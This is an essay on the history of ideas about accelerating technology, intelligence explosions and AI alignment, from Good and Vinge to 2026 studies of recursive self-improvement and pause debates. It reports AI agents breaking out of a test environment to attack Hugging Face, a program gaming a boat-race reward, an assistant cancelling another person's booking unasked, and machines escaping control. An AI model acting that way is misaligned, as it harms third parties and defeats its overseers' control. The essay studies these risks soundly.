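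In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress found no direct way to measure technological change, so it used output per man-hour, the goods and services produced in a year divided by the hours worked. The commission knew that education, health and equipment also affect this figure, but reasoned that any technological upheaval large enough to transform the economy ought to show up in it.

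From about 1910 to 1945, private businesses and farms raised their output per man-hour by 2 per cent a year. Between 1947 and 1965 it grew by about 3.2 per cent a year. Output per man-hour doubles in 35 years at the first rate and in 22 at the second. This was acceleration in the stronger sense. Without farming, however, annual growth rose only from 2 per cent to 2.5. More than half of the acceleration therefore came from agriculture and had little to do with computers. Tractors, fertilisers and harvesting machines had allowed far fewer people to grow more food.

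The Commission also asked how long discoveries took to reach the market. Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations for it and reported these average times in years:

| Period | From discovery to recognised commercial potential | From there to a product on sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–1944 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–1964 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Almost all the time saved was in the first step. The Commission reported that every step had become faster, but Lynn's figures show that the second slowed slightly between the wars. Consumer innovations took 20 years in total and industrial ones 34. Projects with federal funding took 19 years, and those funded by private industry took 31.

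Twenty cases divided among three periods leave about seven in each, so one or two unusual innovations could change an average by years. The method also makes recent progress look faster, because a discovery from 1948 could be in the sample only if it was put to use within 17 years, while one from 1890 could have taken up to 75.

The economist Edwin Mansfield examined 12 innovations in four industries, including diesel locomotives and continuous mining machines. The average wait between invention and first use was again about 14 years. It then took between one and 15 years for half the firms in an industry to follow. Mansfield found only a slight and unclear tendency for innovations to spread faster than in the past. According to Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024), a well-known modern chart of how quickly American households took up the telephone and later products has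 fairly accurate data, but its message that people adopt new things ever faster is only partly true.

The Commission concluded that the pace had increased in recent decades and might increase further, but that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred". Its members did not expect one in the next decade. If a discovery needed 14 years to reach the market and another five to have a large effect, anything that would matter by 1976 had to be in commercial development already. This reasoning was sound for a ten-year forecast. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, but it changed little in the wider economy before 1976.

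Members drew opposite conclusions from the same figures. Reuther and four others wanted a more urgent report and pointed to a rise of more than 50 per cent in the rate of productivity growth. That figure is correct if farming is included, but without farming the rise is 25 per cent. Philip Sporn, of the American Electric Power Company, thought the report gave too little credit to technology, and he described automation as a logical extension of 200 years of progress.

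### Unemployment and the horses

On unemployment, the Commission sided with Bell. Its members accepted that technology determined which people lost their jobs, as in coal mining, where employment fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1954. But they wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work," and attributed the general level of unemployment to weak demand. If output per hour and the number of workers both grow, people have to buy more goods each year or some workers will have nothing to do.

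They had good evidence for this. After the government cut taxes in 1964, unemployment fell from 5.4 per cent to about 4, although industry was using no fewer machines. Vietnam War spending helped lower it further, so the later figures are a poorer test of peacetime policy.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected in December 1966 that the Commission's method could not have detected a real break in the trend. He imagined a commission on the future of horses in 1907. The number of American horses had always grown, their hours of work were falling and they were eating more oats, so the commission would have predicted more of the same. After 1910 cars, trucks and tractors put most of the horses out of work, and no increase in total demand could have saved their jobs. Output per horse on the farms would have soared, because fewer horses remained while the harvest grew.

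The fable also shows a gap in Simon's argument. There is always some task at which a horse, or a person, is least inferior to a machine, but the pay for that task may not cover the cost of staying alive. Wiener had made this point when he compared machines to slaves. Unlike horses, people can learn new work, own shares in the machines and vote, and the reviewer thought the last two mattered most. His criticism was that a steady productivity trend is weak evidence about a machine that does not exist yet, a difficulty the Commission had avoided by looking only ten years ahead. He did not claim that machines were about to replace people as they had replaced horses.

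### Why the measures disagree

Around 1960, computing capacity was doubling about every year, the number of scientific journals about every fifteen years, and output per man-hour outside farming about every thirty. A careful person could have reported any of these as the rate at which technology was growing.

A small sector can grow very quickly without much affecting the growth of the whole economy. Suppose computing makes up 0.1 per cent of an economy's output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 per cent. Total growth is 0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 2, or about 2.1 per cent. The economy would not grow much faster until computing became a much larger part of it or changed how people did everything else. American statisticians also treated the price of computers as constant until 1985, so a new machine that was ten times as fast as an old one but sold for the same price counted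 as the same amount of output.

In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (1979), the mechanical engineer John Lienhard compared technologies by how many times better each became in thirty years, which he took as an inventor's working life. Mechanical clocks became about twice as accurate every thirty years for nearly six centuries. The speed of land transport nearly doubled in the same interval, while the speed of flight grew tenfold. The greatest height reached by liquid-fuelled rockets grew at a rate of 807-fold per thirty years, though he had only 25 years of data. On the same scale, von Neumann's computers would have improved about a billionfold.

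Lienhard concluded that rates of improvement were nearly constant until the 1830s and much higher afterwards. But each technology in his examples mostly improved at a steady rate of its own. Land vehicles, for instance, improved no faster after the aeroplane had overtaken them. The acceleration came from newer technologies that improved faster from the start, so it is visible when following the fastest vehicle of each period but not when following only the railway and the car. He also left out technologies once they could improve no further, such as steam power stations, which had come close to the physical limit of their efficiency. His figures therefore cover only technologies that were still improving, and are higher than an average that included the rest would be.

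### What later research found

American productivity growth slowed abruptly from about 1973, within the decade the Commission considered. Hardly anyone in the automation debate had expected a slowdown. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon estimated that output per hour grew by 1.8 per cent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8 per cent from 1920 to 1970, and 1.6 per cent from 1970 to 2014. The acceleration the Commission had measured was real but close to its end. Gordon attributes the acceleration largely to the spread of older inventions such as electricity and the internal combustion engine.

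The Commission had also warned that its pre-war figure included the Depression, which suggests that the Depression had made earlier progress look slow. The economic historian Alexander Field has since argued that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the century. He says firms learned to get much more from the same labour and capital while millions were out of work, and the post-war boom drew on those advances. If he is right, some of what looked new in 1950 had begun twenty years earlier.

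In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared American research effort with its results. They found that the effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not risen. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling at a roughly constant rate, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This explains how the number of scientists Price counted could grow so much faster than output per hour. Counts of researchers or papers mainly measure research effort, and only indirectly its results.

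Their conclusion also depends on measuring an idea by the percentage it adds to productivity, and 2 per cent is a far larger amount in a rich economy than in a poor one. The return on each researcher has fallen much less when measured in extra goods per hour.

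## From accelerating technology to self-improving machines, 1959–2026

Bloom and his colleagues measured how much research people had to do for each improvement, while Good (1959) had earlier asked what would happen if machines did the research. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, he said that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He said machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

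Good made a conditional claim about one kind of machine, while the remark Ulam reported was about a trend in technology as a whole. Good did not start from that trend, and the 1965 paper that made his idea famous cites neither von Neumann nor Ulam among its more than one hundred references. Neither fifty years of acceleration nor fifty years of slowdown in technology would settle whether his claim is true.

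### Good's argument

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would give them the baby Newton. They could educate this machine, explain its own workings to it and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any science had ever progressed.

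He also considered that it might stop because a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can grow too large. But he thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument into a single paragraph. Its steps are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
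2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

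The third step is fairly strong. People will have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a much better designer should be able to improve on their work. But Good compared the machine with one person at a time, and it takes thousands of people to design and build computers. A machine that surpassed any one of them might not surpass the whole group, unless its owners could afford to run many copies.

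The fourth step is the weak one, because each machine may be better than its maker and still make a smaller improvement than its maker did. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 110. The table shows three ways the series could continue.

| Machine | Each gain is half the last | Each gain is the same | Each gain is 1.5 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
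| 1st | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 3rd | 115 | 120 | 125 |
| 4th | 117.5 | 130 | 147.5 |
| 11th | 120 | 200 | 1,233 |

Every machine in the table designs a better one, as Good said it would, but if the gains keep halving, no machine will ever score more than 120. If each design also took half as long as the one before, the scores would reach that limit sooner but would not pass it.

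An explosion in Good's sense could still happen if the gains shrink, because the early gains might be enormous, as he seems to have expected. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it was easier to make people in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He gave no evidence for this, and experience since then offers little support. AI developers have increased the computing power they use to train their models four- or fivefold a year since 2010, doubling it every five or six months, and no single doubling has produced a leap of that kind.

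### Survival, value and a date

Good began the 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He did not explain there what threatened people. He finished his first draft in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He later mentioned problems "created by microbes and men" that such machines might solve.

He also suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much as the economist J. M. Keynes, whose value to the world had been estimated at £100,000 million or more. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, to build it. At those figures, a one in a billion chance of success would justify the cost.

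But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might also make the human race redundant. If disaster would be as bad as success would be good, the project is worth funding only if success is more likely than disaster, however cheap the machine is.

In 1962 Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was better at guessing how people would try to build one. He expected a very large artificial neural network that worked on many things at once, learned from reward and punishment and was good with language, which describes the language models of 2026 fairly well. He also thought tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons, which they do not. Like Licklider, he expected people and computers working closely together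 to do the best intellectual work until such a machine existed.

Good became more worried as he got older. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he still expected the machine within a few decades, but suggested starting an association to deal with its dangers. According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from a 2013 book, Good's former assistant Leslie Pendleton said that he eventually changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. The book quotes a 1998 note in which Good, writing about himself in the third person, suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should have been "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

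In the note, a brief personal statement, Good reverses his view of which outcome of an explosion is more likely, but not his argument that one would happen. He had recognised both possible outcomes since at least 1959.

### Vinge joins the two ideas

Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought Ulam's sentence and Good's argument together in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity.

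Vinge changed the meaning of "singularity" openly. He introduced the sentence as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann, then remarked that von Neumann "is still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. Later writers who cite von Neumann as an early prophet of superintelligence leave out Vinge's distinction.

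Vinge still used acceleration as evidence, basing his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so he could still be right. If he was wrong, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because designers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Processor clock speeds did stop rising quickly around 2005, but manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip and computing power continued to grow.

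Vinge thought that Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. The criticism of Good is a little unfair, since he had mentioned both extermination and redundancy, but he gave each only a few words, while Vinge spent several pages on the subject.

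In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity disappears, and that nothing has to become infinite there. This sense of the word is closer to Ulam's "essential singularity" than to a hyperbolic growth curve.

### Acceleration without Good, and Good without acceleration

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the trend central again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He plotted how much computing power a fixed sum of money could buy, from the punched-card machines of around 1900 to modern chips, and argued that its growth was exponential and speeding up. He dated the Singularity to 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He quoted a shortened version of the "singularity" sentence as von Neumann's and read it as describing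 exponential growth that seems slow before it becomes explosive.

An exponential curve has no point at which it becomes explosive. It looks flat and then steep on any chart, but where it seems to turn steep depends on the years the chart covers. Kurzweil's date therefore depends on the amount of computing he thought would transform human life, which can't be read from the curve. He also assumed that people would sustain this growth, although Bloom and his colleagues later found that doing so took more and more researchers.

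After Vinge and Kurzweil, many writers stopped separating the trend of accelerating technology from the argument about self-improving machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good with the whole idea, though Barrat points out that Good never used the word "singularity". Computerwoche's *QuickStudy*, like the *Forbes* article, misdates von Neumann's remark to 1958.

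Three other writers addressed the gap in Good's fourth step instead of the trend. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers filled it with what he called the proportionality thesis, the premise that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent better than its maker could then design one 10 per cent better than itself, and so on without levelling off. Chalmers accepted that the thesis might be false and that returns might diminish. He also allowed for "defeaters", such as a war or a decision not to build the next machine.

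Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. Suppose it takes two years of thinking to design a computer that is twice as fast. If each new computer designs the next, the second design takes one year, the third six months, and the total never exceeds four years. But the later computers might be no more intelligent than the first, just as a person who thinks a thousand times faster does not automatically have better ideas.

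In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the same gap as a question about investment, asking how much extra intelligence a machine gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He looked for evidence in human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzees', and the difference took a few million years to evolve. Selection pressure apparently did not have to keep increasing to produce each further step, so he thought returns probably do not fall steeply around the human level.

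This evidence is indirect. The cleverer apes did not design their own descendants, so evolution shows what changes to a brain can achieve but not how hard it would be for a brain to make them. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, which Yudkowsky discussed, because only a species whose ancestors became intelligent can study how easily intelligence evolved. He called the whole subject an open problem.

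In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the rate at which a machine's intelligence improves as "optimization power", roughly the amount of skilled effort going into the work, divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. If the machine supplies nearly all the effort, that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays the same, and by a fixed amount each year if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, intelligence can grow hyperbolically. Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because he thought people had used it in too many confused senses.

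Bostrom's fraction shows what to measure, but neither he nor the others had measurements from a machine that was improving itself. In 2014 no machine was doing enough AI research to provide them.

### The missing proviso

People often quote Good's paragraph without the proviso in its last clause. Chalmers stops at "the last invention that man need ever make". organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the sentence there with a full stop and doesn't mark the omission. Vinge and Bostrom keep the proviso. Barrat omits it the first time he quotes the paragraph, then restores it to show his readers what they have probably not seen before.

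The cut changes Good's conclusion about the last invention. He promises that machines will look after every need only if people can control the machine, and he expects them to learn how from the machine itself. Without the proviso, he seems to make that promise unconditionally. The cut doesn't affect his earlier claim that an explosion would happen, which doesn't depend on the proviso.

The problem with that expectation is that people can rely on a machine's advice about controlling it only if it is already honest with them. They therefore need some control before they ask, and Good's word "docile" assumes that they have it. In 1993 Vinge described what might happen if they did not, imagining a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards and offers them helpful advice that would also set him free. At that speed, the prisoner has about 2,700 years to plan for each day that passes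 for the guards.

Good, too, dropped the proviso in the conclusions of his 1965 paper, where he wrote that the machine "will be the last invention that man need make". Someone who quotes only that sentence is quoting him accurately. Vinge printed both passages one after the other, which shows readers that Good was inconsistent.

Barrat also notes that writers usually leave out the opening sentence about survival, and this omission may be more misleading. A reader who sees the proviso but not the opening could think Good wanted to slow down. In 1965 he thought people had to build the machine soon and keep it under control, and he did not say what they should do if they could not do both.

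### Measuring the feedback in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough of the work in AI laboratories for economists to look for Good's feedback in data. Researchers now call this feedback recursive self-improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think the name probably came from Yudkowsky, who was extending Good's argument. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also starts its history with Good, then moves through Yudkowsky to Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement.

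*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's argument does not require a program that rewrites itself. It describes a feedback process that could run through AI agents, people, automatic tests and computing equipment together. Each round's improvements must add to the capacity to make improvements in the next. An AI system could help a great deal with research without doing this.

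Cunningham and his colleagues quote and reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They write that progress might not accelerate even if AI could do all the research, because ideas may become harder to find or something else may hold up the work. They ask whether progress would speed up if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed the same, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, a much stronger meaning than Good's.

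Their test uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Suppose AI methods become 1 per cent more efficient, meaning that developers need about 1 per cent less computing to train an equally good model. If the rate of further discovery then rises by more than 1 per cent, progress accelerates by itself, but if it rises by less, the percentage growth rate gradually falls. The condition for acceleration is the same as b above zero in the equation von Foerster applied to population.

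To estimate the strength of the loop, they multiply three numbers:

- **Return to research.** They assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI methods both triple each year, which gives a return of 1.
- **Effect of better methods on capability.** They measure capability with an index from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many tests. Their figure is 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
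- **Effect of capability on research.** They estimate that each extra point on the index has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent since developers began using AI agents to write code.

The product is 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or about 0.6. It has to exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself, so each point would have to raise productivity by about 15 per cent instead of 9. Cunningham and his colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening yet, but they do not rule it out in the near future because they find that the effect has been getting stronger.

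A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. If people and computing power keep growing at steady rates, a loop of 0.6 would eventually make progress about 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as without the loop. Developers could therefore see AI speed up their work considerably without being near an explosion.

The 9 per cent figure is the least certain of the three. Cunningham and his colleagues based it on how much engineers say AI has helped them, and such reports vary widely. Technical workers in a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported roughly fourfold gains from its Claude Mythos Preview model. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Lines of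 code, like Price's counts of scientific papers, measure activity better than results.

The economists also describe another way to estimate this effect, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI models by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. That number represents the value of better models relative to running more of them. On this method, an effect of 9 per cent would mean that laboratories spend at least 30 per cent of their research budgets on running models, and an effect of 15 per cent would mean at least half. Cunningham and his colleagues have almost no data on the share but think it is still low. If so, either the 9 per cent is too high or the range of 0.15 to 0.3, which comes from older studies, is too low. The share is changing fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold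 in six months.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. Training would still need about half as much computing power as before, because the other process has not changed. Progress would speed up and then stall unless AI could improve the second process too. Phil Trammell's July 2026 report for Epoch AI, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites, is about a different limit, which is that some research cannot run in parallel. A thousand machines cannot finish a month-long experiment in an hour if each stage depends on the last.

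AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. It learns most easily when a computer can check the answer at once, as in making a program run faster. Wiener had given a similar reason for expecting machines to learn checkers more easily than translation. If AI improved this unevenly, progress on the laboratories' own tests could accelerate while the rest of the economy changed little. Good's definition excluded this case because his machine surpassed people in every intellectual activity before it designed anything.

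## Wiener and von Neumann in later arguments about preventing harm from AI

Writers on preventing harm from AI often quote Wiener's 1960 warning about the purpose people put into a machine. They quote von Neumann less often, but they have repeated much of his 1955 argument about prohibition in disputes over slowing AI down.

### Russell and the off switch

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, did the most to make Wiener's sentence familiar. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that AI researchers worked from a mistaken model, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Russell quoted Wiener and took "the purpose put into the machine" to mean this objective. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine does more harm because it is better at achieving that objective.

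Russell usually illustrates the problem with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, quotes Russell as saying that the danger lies in the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of using an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. Wiener warned of the same two problems, a wrong purpose and too little time to correct it.

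Wiener and Russell proposed different remedies. Wiener told people to be "quite sure" that they had chosen the right purpose, but Russell thinks they never can be. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that people cannot necessarily put their values into words, so machines should pursue what people want while remaining uncertain about what that is. *Human Compatible* sets out three principles for such machines: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and it learns about them mainly from what people do.

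Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it has a plan that it thinks is equally likely to be worth 30 or −20 to its owner. If it goes ahead, the average result is (30 − 20)/2, or 5. If it does nothing, the result is 0. If it shows her the plan first, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so the average is 30/2, or 15, the best of the three results.

This works only if the owner can judge the plan. If she is right with probability p, asking her is worth 15p − 10(1 − p), or 25p − 10, which is more than 5 only when p is above 0.6. Someone with two seconds to look at a plan she does not understand may well be right less often. A machine that followed Russell's principles and estimated p to be below 0.6 would go ahead without her. Russell's design reduces the danger of a badly stated purpose, but people still need the time and information that Wiener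 thought a fast machine could take away.

### Victories on points

Brian Christian, a technology writer, brought the subject to a wider public in 2020 with *The Alignment Problem*. A review printed by the book's publisher defines the problem in Wiener's words, as a gap between "the purpose put into the machine" and "the purpose we really desire".

One of Christian's examples is a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play the game by rewarding it for its score, which they expected to reflect how well it raced. The program found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and drove in circles hitting them. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the course, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average. Wiener had warned about war-game machines that win "a nominal victory on points", and this program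 did the same in a harmless game.

Readers have long enjoyed the war-game example. In *Aivar Kulli ajalootund. Tehisaru vanaisa Norbert Wiener* (2026), Kull recommends Wiener as one of the most reliable guides to today's debates about AI, and reprints part of Gustav Naan's introductory essay to a 1969 Estonian translation. Naan imagined a computer that calculates a nuclear strategy and predicts a brilliant victory, with enemy losses twice those of its own side. When asked for figures, it gives the losses as 210 per cent of the enemy's population and 105 per cent of the home population.

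A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of the test environment during a cybersecurity test. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the solutions, and attacked its systems. HotNews.ro's *O problemă tehnologică teoretizată cu decenii în urmă a devenit realitate* (2026), a Romanian summary of an article in The Conversation, applies Wiener's sentence to the incident.

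Wiener's point about late correction also fits this incident, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time but did not know that it needed to. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

HotNews.ro also describes a smaller case from Australia. A man asked an AI assistant whether it could move one of his gym bookings to an earlier time, and it cancelled another person's reservation to make room, without being told to. The harm was trivial, but the man had left out something he cared about, as people do in the stories about wishes that Wiener liked.

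These cases support the claim that Wiener anticipated the alignment problem, but he missed at least two parts of it. First, he did not explain why a machine without a will of its own would try to gain power. Later writers, including Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2014, argued that access, money and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable machine may seek them whatever its goal. This argument is a better answer to Samuel than Wiener's comparison with a clever slave. OpenAI's agents apparently broke out for this kind of reason, because outside access could help them with the test.

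Wiener also wrote as if people could put a purpose directly into a machine. The developers of language models instead train them on large amounts of text and then reward the answers that human or automatic judges prefer. A model trained this way may learn to please its judges rather than to tell the truth. Its developers could then know exactly what they wanted and still get a machine that pursued something else. Wiener came close to describing this problem when he wrote that the designer of a learning program no longer knows what policy it follows, but he did not suggest that the program might end up with a different goal.

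### Whose purpose?

In Slate's *What Would the Father of Cybernetics Think About A.I. Today?* (2019), the physicist Seth Lloyd called *The Human Use of Human Beings* both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong". Wiener had expected the price of a computer to fall from hundreds of thousands of dollars to tens of thousands, and had not foreseen how the transistor would affect it. Lloyd thought Wiener's emphasis on control had also kept him from imagining innovation that starts at the bottom of society and spreads without anyone directing it.

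Lloyd credited Wiener with foreseeing that people would hand control of society to an artificial intelligence, which would then wreak havoc. But Wiener's book includes his reply to Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar who, in a 1948 review of *Cybernetics*, had imagined a machine for governing whole populations. Wiener wrote that nobody needed to fear such a machine taking control by itself, because it was far too crude. He thought the real danger was that a small group might use it to increase their power over everyone else.

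In that case the machine does what its owner really wants, as it does in most of the harms Wiener wrote about before 1960. An employer who replaces his workers with an automatic factory, or an air force that orders a guided missile, may state its purpose perfectly and get the result it intended. Making machines follow their owners' wishes more closely would not help the workers or the people the missile hits, and it could make matters worse for them.

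Not all writers on AI risk have forgotten this. Russell's *Human Compatible* includes a chapter on surveillance, autonomous weapons and the loss of work, and he has campaigned for a ban on such weapons. But a reader who knows only the 1960 sentence could easily think that Wiener's main worry was the technical problem of stating goals. Arbesman, in *The Monkey's Paw, Norbert Wiener, and the Alignment Problem* (2023), reads *God and Golem, Inc.* as a discussion of alignment and stresses Wiener's advice to use feedback to find out what people want. This describes part of the book fairly, but the book also attacks businessmen and officials who use machines to avoid blame.

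### Separating the lions from the lambs

Von Neumann thought that nobody could keep harmful techniques separate from useful ones for long. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, proposed in a 2002 paper and developed in *Superintelligence*, requires separating them at least partly, so that protection against a danger arrives before the danger does.

Bostrom accepted much of von Neumann's view of the long run. He conjectured that unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that technology can provide. But he thought people could influence the order in which these capabilities arrive, and that the order might determine whether anyone survives.

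Suppose a dangerous technique will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, leaving five years without protection. If extra funding brings the defence forward by three years, the gap shrinks to two. But if the same research also brings the danger forward by two years, the gap is four, and if it brings the danger forward by three, the funding has not shortened the gap at all. In effect, von Neumann's claim about lions and lambs is that the last case is normal.

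The history of AI offers some evidence for von Neumann's view that useful and harmful techniques are hard to separate. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a program by asking people which of two results they preferred. They hoped it would help with goals that nobody could write down as a formula, which was Wiener's problem. Developers later used the method to make language models follow instructions, which helped turn them into products such as ChatGPT. Their commercial success brought more money and competition into the field. But better security against the theft of a finished model makes the model safer without making it more capable, so safety work does not always advance capabilities. Even separating the two for only five years could allow time to develop a defence.

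### Grace's list of abandoned technologies

For years, many people who feared advanced AI thought slowing it down was hopeless, for much the same reasons von Neumann had given. Katja Grace, the founder of the research group AI Impacts, challenged them in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argued that societies often forgo valuable technologies or greatly slow their development. Her examples include human cloning, the genetic modification of people, nuclear power, geoengineering and many kinds of medical research.

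One of her cases is close to what people later proposed for AI. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, because the experiments might create dangerous organisms. The following year they met at Asilomar in California, agreed on safety precautions, and went back to work, all without needing a world government or a disaster to persuade them.

Her list is strong evidence against the view that people always develop whatever they can, but weaker evidence about an arms race, because most of the technologies on it offer no great military advantage. Biological weapons do, or at least some governments have thought so. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Von Neumann had predicted that states would gain by breaking a ban on a technique with military value.

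Grace also questioned whether anyone should want to win a race to build AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This may not hold if the winner could lose control of the machine. Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing control harms both sides equally. The chance of losing control is 10 per cent if one side races and 20 per cent if both do, and two racers are equally likely to win. The table shows the average result for one side.

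| | Loss of control costs 300 | Loss of control costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Race while the rival pauses | +60 | −10 |
| Pause while the rival races | −30 | −100 |
| Both race | −20 | −160 |

Each side should race in the first column and pause in the second, whatever its rival does. In the first column, both therefore end up at −20 instead of 0. Two sides that agree about the odds can still behave differently because they disagree about how bad the accident would be. Governments' beliefs about the danger matter as much as their power to enforce an agreement, but von Neumann wrote almost entirely about enforcement.

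### The letter and the essay of 2026

In March 2023 an open letter called on developers to stop training more powerful models for six months. The leading companies continued training them, as von Neumann would have expected. In late July 2026, shortly after news of the attack on Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of these companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, reprints the open letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The signers wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow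 everyone at once, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

By one count using LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's and DeepMind's. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter far too mild. He wrote that experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at anywhere from 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed this much about a bridge, it would be closed immediately.

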